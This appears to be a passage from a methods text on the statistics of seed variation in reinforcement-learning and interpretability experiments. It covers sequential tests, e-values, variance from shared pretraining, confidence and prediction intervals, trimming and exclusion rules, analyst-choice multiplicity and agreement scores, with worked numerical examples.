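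Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, solve this by dividing the permitted error among the stages. Their method compares the scores of two or more RL algorithms. For two algorithms, it works like this:

1. Fix the batch size N and the maximum number of stages L, for instance five runs and six stages.
2. Train N networks with each algorithm and calculate the difference in total score.
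3. Shuffle the algorithm labels within each batch many times, recalculating the difference each time.
4. Set a threshold that shuffled data would cross for the first time at this stage with a probability of at most α/L.
5. Stop if the real difference exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, train another batch, up to the maximum.

The probabilities over all L stages add up to at most α. In one example, five runs of each algorithm were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO on a simulated running robot. On a hopping robot, the same comparison used the maximum of 30 runs each without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues recommend that N × L be at least 30, because the method compares average scores only approximately when samples are small.

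For a per-unit effect within one recipe, the experimenter can flip the signs of the networks' effects instead of shuffling labels. This assumes that if the unit did nothing, positive and negative effects of a given size would be equally likely. With six stages, the p-value threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and reaching it takes at least eight networks, so an experiment that trains networks in batches of five can't stop before the second stage.

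E-values, a newer approach, remove the need to plan the stages. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to a gambler's winnings from betting against "no effect" in a fair game. If there is no effect, a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps reinvesting has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the experimenter checks.

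Suppose the experimenter predicts that ablating a unit lowers the return, and that without a real effect each network's return would be equally likely to rise or fall. They multiply their stake by 1.8 when a network agrees with the prediction and by 0.2 when it doesn't. These multipliers average to 1, so the bet is fair if there is no effect. Five agreeing networks give 1.8⁵ = 18.9, just short of 20, and six give 34. If one network disagrees, reaching 20 takes eight that agree, or nine networks in total. A one-sided sign test with a fixed number of networks needs five that agree, so being able to stop at any time requires one extra network when all of them agree.

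This example is a likelihood ratio that uses only the direction of each effect. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) connects it to a sequential test devised by Abraham Wald. In *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) give a version for the size of a normally distributed effect, with intervals that stay valid at every sample size.

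Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, extends these tests to data that come in groups, such as many measurements from each patient. The sample size is the number of groups, and the evidence changes only when a group is complete. For policies, each network is a group and its episodes are the measurements, so evidence accumulates one network at a time. Lindon also notes that e-values from independent studies can be multiplied, which would let a second laboratory add its own seeds to an earlier result.

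### Reseeding only part of the training

Researchers often start several RL runs from one pretrained model, called the parent here, because repeating pretraining takes too much compute. The resulting networks then share any chance effects of the parent's pretraining.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, worked out what sharing a source of randomness does to an average. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation that the shared source creates between runs, the mean of k runs has variance

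V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

The second term approaches ρV as k grows, so extra runs eventually do little to reduce the variance. If σ_P² is the variance between pretrained parents and σ_R² is the variance between RL runs from the same parent, the mean over n runs from one parent has variance σ_P² + σ_R²/n. When the two variances are equal, the mean over ten RL runs from one parent is only as precise as the mean over about 1.8 fully independent networks.

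The spread among the ten runs estimates only σ_R², so it doesn't reveal the problem. An interval calculated from that spread is valid for RL runs from that parent, which may be enough if everyone will use the same parent. It is too narrow for a claim about the whole recipe, including pretraining.

An experimenter who can afford several parents faces the same trade-off as before, with pretraining in place of training and RL runs in place of episodes. The best number of RL runs per parent is

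√[(σ_R²/σ_P²) × (cost of pretraining / cost of one RL run)].

With equal variances and pretraining 100 times as expensive as an RL run, this gives ten runs per parent.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested the idea on five supervised-learning tasks. Their ideal procedure repeated everything for each run, including the search for good training settings, and took 1,070 hours for 100 runs. When they tuned once and varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were about as informative as two ideal runs, even on the task where this worked best. When they also varied the data split, data order and other random choices, 100 runs took 21 hours and were as informative as 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

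Redrawing more sources of randomness in each run takes almost no extra compute. Otherwise, ρ can be close to 1, as in Elliott and colleagues' reruns from fixed initial weights.

### Language-model policies

Studies of RL on large language models rarely repeat pretraining, and many don't repeat the RL stage either. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) trained language models to act in simulated households and online shops. Each result in its original main experiments comes from one run with seed 0, and its additional experiments use two seeds. It correctly counts an interrupted and resumed run as one seed.

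*PRIOR* (2026) ran three RL seeds from each of two starting points for a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The standard deviation of final accuracy across seeds was 0.19 percentage points for one starting point and 1.08 for the other. With only three runs each, this nearly sixfold difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 if the scores are normally distributed), so the smaller figure is a poor basis for planning another experiment.

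The same amount of compute allows more seeds with smaller models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs in about 235 GPU-hours, including five seeds for each of 20 variants of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. However, results from small models can fail to hold in larger ones, as the method that scored worst at 1.5 billion parameters scored best at 7 billion.

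Li also found that a bug in passing on the seed had made supervised runs identical to each other even when their seeds differed, and had done the same to preference-training runs. Anyone who relied on those runs would have estimated the between-seed variance as zero. Comparing the final weights of two runs would expose the error in seconds.

A single run can still support a claim about a large effect. In an experiment with one run per condition, Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a dispatcher of trading ships who follows a charter of rules. After further training on examples where following the rules was also the profitable choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of decisions where rules and profit conflicted. When 2% of those examples favoured profit over the rules, the figure was 13%. Variation between runs would need a standard deviation of about 28 points to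 explain this 77-point gap at the usual 5% level. A 2-point gap would need a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, and one of the two spreads in *PRIOR* is larger than that.

Some properties also vary much less between seeds than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more across three seeds than with any change of data or recipe, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, averaging 132 to 152 words. The paper recommends repeating one training run before comparing recipes, to show which measurements are stable enough to compare.

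For internal effects, a shared parent makes units much easier to match across RL runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used one fixed sparse autoencoder to follow the same features through training. The features that grew stronger as reward increased mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the boundaries between reasoning steps. It then checked independently trained RL models and found that short RL training mainly made answers easier to extract. This supports the behavioural conclusion across runs but doesn't show that the same features grew stronger in each run. Measuring those features in the other models would require no further training.

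## Reporting variation across seeds

A paper might state that ablating a unit lowered the return by "9.4 ± 2.2 points (n = 5)". The five could be networks, checkpoints, analysis seeds or episodes. The number after the ± sign also has several common meanings. If the five are networks, the 95% interval for the mean effect runs from about 3 to 16 if 2.2 is a standard error, but from about 7 to 12 if it is a standard deviation.

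Norton's Pong tables contain scores such as +18.4 ± 0.4. Each score comes from one network tested over 100 episodes, so the ± can only reflect evaluation noise. The scores of the three networks with frozen features have a standard deviation of 2.6, more than six times the 0.4 in that example.

### What a per-unit result has to state

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Networks trained and networks analysed | An effect in 5 of 5 networks means less if they are the survivors of 20 training runs |
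| The rule for excluding runs | A rule based on the ablation result can guarantee the conclusion |
| What differed between runs | Networks that share initial weights or a pretrained parent vary less than fully independent ones |
| Episodes per condition and the limit on episode length | Few episodes add noise, and a short limit can hide large effects |
| The rule for matching units, and how many networks had no match | A wrong match looks like a missing effect |
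| The control and its effect | Ablating almost any unit changes behaviour somewhat |
| Units tested, and how the experimenter chose the one reported | The largest of many noisy effects is large by chance |

The average can change noticeably depending on whether unmatched networks are left out or counted as zero. In the earlier five-seed example, ablation lowered the return by 12, 9, 14, 1 and 11 points, a mean drop of 9.4. If the matching rule had found no counterpart in the fourth network, leaving that network out would raise the mean to 11.5, which describes only the networks that have the unit. Counting it as zero would give 9.2, which describes all networks from the recipe.

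Papers often omit the limit on episode length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to build up speed to leave a valley. Shorter limits made the average score look better and the runs look more alike, because they capped how much a stuck agent could lose in an episode. A limit also caps the loss of an ablated policy that wanders without finishing.

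### Standard deviation, standard error and the next run

For K networks whose measured effects have a standard deviation of s, the usual summaries are:

| Summary | Formula | Five-seed example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | s | 5.0 | How much the networks differ |
| Standard error | s/√K | 2.2 | The typical error of the mean |
| 95% confidence interval | mean ± t × s/√K | 3.2 to 15.6 | Plausible values for the recipe's mean effect |
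| 95% prediction interval | mean ± t × s√(1 + 1/K) | −5.9 to 24.7 | The measured effect in one new network |

The standard deviation is the right figure for planning another experiment, since the number of seeds needed depends on it. More runs make the estimate more accurate but do not shrink it. The confidence interval suits questions about averages, such as whether training on more levels with enemies makes an enemy-detecting unit more important. The prediction interval suits a laboratory repeating the experiment with one new network, or a developer retraining a policy once. In the example, the prediction interval includes zero, so the next network may show no drop even though the mean drop is clearly above zero.

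The standard error is useful in calculations but makes a poor error bar. With five networks, the range within one standard error of the sample mean contains the true mean only 63% of the time, and readers often mistake it for a 95% interval.

In the example, the first three networks' drops of 12, 9 and 14 give a confidence interval of 5.4 to 17.9 and a prediction interval of −0.8 to 24.2. The fourth network's drop of 1 is outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval. This can happen because the confidence interval is for the mean drop, not for the drop in an individual network. With K networks, the prediction interval is √(K + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval, which is 2.4 times with five networks and 4.6 times with 20.

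The prediction formula assumes normally distributed effects. Without that assumption, the chance that a new network's effect falls between the smallest and largest of K earlier ones is (K − 1)/(K + 1), or two thirds with five. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which contain at least a stated share of all networks with a stated confidence. In one example, they used 50 runs to calculate a range covering 90% of agents with 95% confidence. The range from the lowest to the highest result meets that standard with 46 or more runs. With five runs, it covers 90% of networks with only 8% confidence.

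### Resampling runs, not episodes

The bootstrap, used earlier to resample test cases, can also give a confidence interval for a recipe's mean effect without assuming a normal distribution. The experimenter draws K networks with replacement from the K available, averages their measured effects, and repeats both steps about 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages are the ends of the interval.

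The resampling has to draw networks because it imitates repeating the experiment with new training runs. Drawing from the pooled episodes would be pseudo-replication again. Also redrawing the episodes within each drawn network makes the interval slightly too wide, because the measured effects already contain evaluation noise.

Even when it resamples networks, this percentile bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. In the five-seed example it gives 5.0 to 12.6, about 40% narrower than the t interval of 3.2 to 15.6. One reason is that it doesn't allow for error in the estimated standard deviation, as the larger t multiplier does. The interval also can't extend beyond the lowest and highest effects in the sample. With three networks, it runs exactly from the lowest effect to the highest, because all three draws pick the lowest network in 1 of 27 resamples (3.7%), more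 than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, and the same is true of the highest. If each effect is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, all three fall on the same side in 25% of experiments, and this "95%" interval then misses the mean.

| Networks | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate coverage of a 95% percentile bootstrap interval, for normally distributed effects | 75% | 84% | 90% | 93% |

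This fits the doubled false-positive rate that Colas and colleagues measured for the bootstrap with five runs per group. When they compared two algorithm variants with five runs each, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the difference was not significant by the t-test. The t-test can also give a false positive. In another of their comparisons, the difference between two groups of five runs was significant by both methods (p = 0.031 by the t-test), although both groups used the same algorithm and code.

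No method can make up for a type of run that is missing from the sample. Patterson and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on a small navigation task in which about 5% of runs fail badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no failure. In one such sample, four of the intervals they calculated missed the true mean. The percentile bootstrap became accurate at about 20 runs. Intervals from a more cautious method, based on Bernstein's inequality, did contain the true mean, but they were so wide that detecting a difference between two algorithms took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

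Guides to RL experiments disagree about which interval to use by default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrap intervals as often more robust, especially for scores combined across tasks. Patterson and colleagues also start from the bootstrap, but switch to the t interval if the data look roughly normal. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test. A per-unit effect usually comes from one task and fewer than 20 networks, where the bootstrap is weakest, so the t interval, shown alongside every network's effect, is the better choice. With 50 seeds, as in Corazza and colleagues' plots, the two methods give nearly the same interval for well-behaved data.

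### When trimming removes the finding

RL benchmarks often contain dozens of games, and a few extreme scores can dominate the average. To limit their influence, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposes the interquartile mean. This method puts the scores of all runs on all tasks on a common scale, pools them, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 20 tasks and ten runs of each, it averages the middle 100 of 200 scores.

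A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the interquartile mean by resampling the runs of each task separately and recalculating the mean each time. Each resample has the same number of runs from each task, so easy tasks can't become more common by chance. When there are many tasks, the resulting intervals are reasonably accurate from about ten runs per task but too narrow with three. They are less useful for a single task.

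The interquartile mean works well when the extremes come from tasks that are trivial or nearly impossible for every algorithm. In a study of mechanisms, however, the extremes may be the most informative networks. The interquartile mean for the five-seed example is 10.7, which excludes the network in which ablation lowered the return by only 1 point. It would still be 10.7 if ablation had raised that network's return by 100 points. In a large sample, up to a quarter of networks could lack the unit without bringing the interquartile mean near zero.

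Patterson and colleagues make the same objection about returns. Some of their deep Q-learning agents flew off the screen in a moon-landing game, and others learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode. Trimming these runs would hide a fault of the algorithm. They also compare trimming to rat experiments, where researchers often exclude animals that perform badly. Biologists have a reason to do this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but RL researchers usually have no such independent reason to discard a run.

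A median also fails to show that some networks differ from it, but this does little harm if the report says how many do. For example, "a median drop of 11 points, and close to zero in one of five networks" includes the information that trimming removes.

### Results from successful runs only

Experimenters often analyse only the networks that learned the task, since a policy that plays badly may have no mechanism worth explaining. The results then describe only successful runs, so readers need to know how rare those runs are. Norton found that only two of 14 ordinary Pong networks, with no frozen layers, reached expert play. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 4% to 40%.

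The apparent success rate depends on which networks a reader looks at. Two of the three ordinary networks in Norton's main ablation table are experts, as are four of the nine in a comparison across two software frameworks. All of these figures are correct, but only the 2-of-14 figure estimates how often someone using the first framework's recipe would succeed.

Analyzing only successful networks can also inflate an ablation effect, because networks with higher scores can lose more points. In Pong, where the minimum score is −21, a network that scores +20 can lose 41 points, while one that scores −15 can lose only six.

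Excluding networks based on the result of the ablation is a more serious problem. Norton's summary table lists between two and five active units for Freeway, but the Freeway row includes only networks in which removing those units destroyed performance. Norton states this rule and reports that removing the units made no difference in one other network from the same framework or in the networks from the second framework. The abstract says that removing the active units reduces play to a random level in all four games, but for Freeway this is true only of the networks that remain after the exclusions.

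A safer rule uses only the intact return and a threshold chosen before any ablation. The failed runs are still worth analysing because they provide a comparison for the successful ones. In Norton's nine-network comparison, nearly all 64 units were active in every network, so the number of active units could not separate good players from bad ones. A measure of how many independent dimensions the next layer's activity fills did separate them. It was at most 12.6 in the four experts and at least 17.7 in the other five. If the measure were unrelated to skill, a perfect separation in either direction would occur 1.6% of the time. Norton calls the pattern suggestive, because one more network in the gap would undo it.

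### Choices made by the analyst

Two researchers who study the same network can also reach different conclusions because they choose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that He and colleagues also used. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, which prompted Mahale to ask whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation.

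The study crossed seven choices, including the discovery method, the replacement values for ablation, the measure of success and the cut-off for circuit size. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it was mostly in the early, middle or late layers and how many components it had.

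Two of these analyses, chosen at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the circuit was widely distributed and in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it was small and in the late layers. Using the same measure of success for all analyses reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice reduced it by no more than about three percentage points. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers the circuit was in.

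Mahale's discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, so the results don't imply that the methods find nothing. The 73.2% figure also depends on the grid, which treats every combination as equally likely, whereas real analysts probably favour a few. The combinations that produced no circuit were unevenly distributed across the measures of success. One measure lost 0.3% of its combinations and another lost 78%, so the first supplied 52% of the final statements instead of the planned 25%. Mahale reports these losses in full, so readers can judge how they affect the result.

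Using the same seed barely reduced the disagreement, from 73.2% to 73.1%. But Mahale's seeds only select the test prompts, so they correspond to evaluation seeds. Because the study examined a single trained model, it gives no information about variation across training seeds.

An experimenter studying policies can apply the same idea on a small scale. Three replacement values, two matching thresholds and two outcome measures give 12 analyses of the same networks, with no extra training. The report can give the range of the 12 mean effects and mark the analysis chosen in advance. The 12 results aren't independent evidence, and analysing five networks in 12 ways still gives K = 5. Mahale calculates no p-values across the combinations for the same reason.

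### Agreement scores

Some researchers propose summarizing stability in one number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, define cross-seed agreement as the average similarity between every pair of results:

agreement = [1 / K(K − 1)] × Σ similarity(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j.

Here K is the number of runs of the method, each with a different seed, and the similarity could be the share of features that match. The formula also works for K separately trained policies once the experimenter has matched their units.

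Very different results can earn the same score. Suppose a method picks out ten important units in each of five networks, and similarity is the share of units that two networks have in common:

| | Shared core | One exception |
|---|---|---|
| Units found in all five networks | 6 | 0 |
| Units found in exactly four networks | 0 | 10 |
| Units found in only one network | 20 | 10 |
| Cross-seed agreement | 0.6 | 0.6 |

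In the "shared core" case, every pair of networks has six units in common. In the other case, four networks are identical and the fifth shares nothing with them, so six of the ten pairs score 1 and four score 0. A researcher should describe the first case as a common mechanism with individual additions, and the second as two different mechanisms. Barez and colleagues advise listing which findings recur in all seeds and which are specific to one. Such a list would distinguish the two cases.

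The score also needs a chance level. Random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touched every component of Mahale's model, so they always produced the same statement, and their perfect agreement was uninformative. An interval for the score should come from resampling networks rather than pairs, because the ten pairs among five networks are not independent. When a resample contains the same network twice, the pair formed by the two copies has to be left out.

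Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine three properties in a reliability index:

index = 3 / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃).

R₁ is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the component scores from repeated runs of the method. R₂ is the size of the intervention's effect, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. R₃ is 1 minus the ratio of the effect's standard deviation to the absolute value of its mean, with negative results set to zero. The index is the harmonic mean of these three values, so it is low if any one of them is low.

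The index doesn't show which component is low. A small but consistent effect (R₁ = 0.9, R₂ = 0.3, R₃ = 0.9) scores 0.54, and so does a large but inconsistent one (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). If the rankings from different runs are unrelated, R₁ is 0.5 rather than 0, so the index is still 0.71 when the other two components are 0.9. A unit whose effect is +10 in half the networks and −10 in the other half scores zero, as does a unit that has no effect in any network.

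Seth and colleagues designed the index for repeated analyses of one model and left large-scale measurements to future work. Applying it to retrained policies would also require matching their units before calculating ρ. Listing the three components separately is more informative, but can still hide a pattern. R₃ is 0.46 both for the five-seed example and for drops of 3.0, 6.2, 9.4, 12.6 and 15.8, even though no network stands apart in the second set.

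### A model report

Five networks are few enough to show individually. The table below adds invented intact returns, match qualities and control effects to the five-seed example. The brackets give 95% intervals for evaluation noise.

| Training seed | Intact return | Correlation with the pilot unit | Drop when the unit is ablated | Drop for matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.91 | 12 (9.1 to 14.9) | 1 |
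| 2 | 38 | 0.88 | 9 (6.1 to 11.9) | 0 |
| 3 | 44 | 0.93 | 14 (11.1 to 16.9) | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.62 | 1 (−1.9 to 3.9) | 1 |
| 5 | 39 | 0.90 | 11 (8.1 to 13.9) | −1 |

Two sentences of text are enough to go with it:

> We trained five networks from new initial weights and included all of them in the analysis. In each network, we tested one unit on 100 pairs of episodes. We chose the unit in a separate pilot network and found its counterpart in each of the five by matching activity (correlation of at least 0.6). Replacing the unit's activation with its mean lowered the return by 9.4 points on average (95% t interval over networks 3.2 to 15.6, standard deviation 5.0), compared with 0.6 for matched controls. Evaluation noise could explain the drop in seed 4.

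The table also shows that seed 4 has by far the weakest match, so that network may contain the right unit somewhere else. The averages alone would hide this possibility, which is a good reason to follow Agarwal and colleagues' advice to publish the results of every run.

The wording of the conclusion depends on the number of networks. If all of them show the effect, the evidence allows the following:

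| Training seeds | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In this network, ablating the unit lowers the return"; "this recipe can produce such a unit" | "Agents trained this way rely on the unit" |
| 3 | "The return fell in all three networks, by 12, 9 and 14 points" | "Most networks" or "typically" |
| 10 or more | "Most networks trained this way show the effect", with the mean and its interval | "All networks", or "nearly all" with only ten seeds |

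*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". That is fair for a claim about a training recipe but too harsh for a claim about the particular network trained with that seed.

Even one or two exceptions can limit what a report can claim about how common an effect is. If nine of ten networks show the effect, the exact 95% interval for its prevalence starts at 56%, so "most" is justified. With eight of ten, the interval starts at 44%, which is too low for "most", and the report should give only the count, "eight of the ten networks". In the five-seed example, the report can state that four of the five networks show the effect but can't generalize about how common it is.
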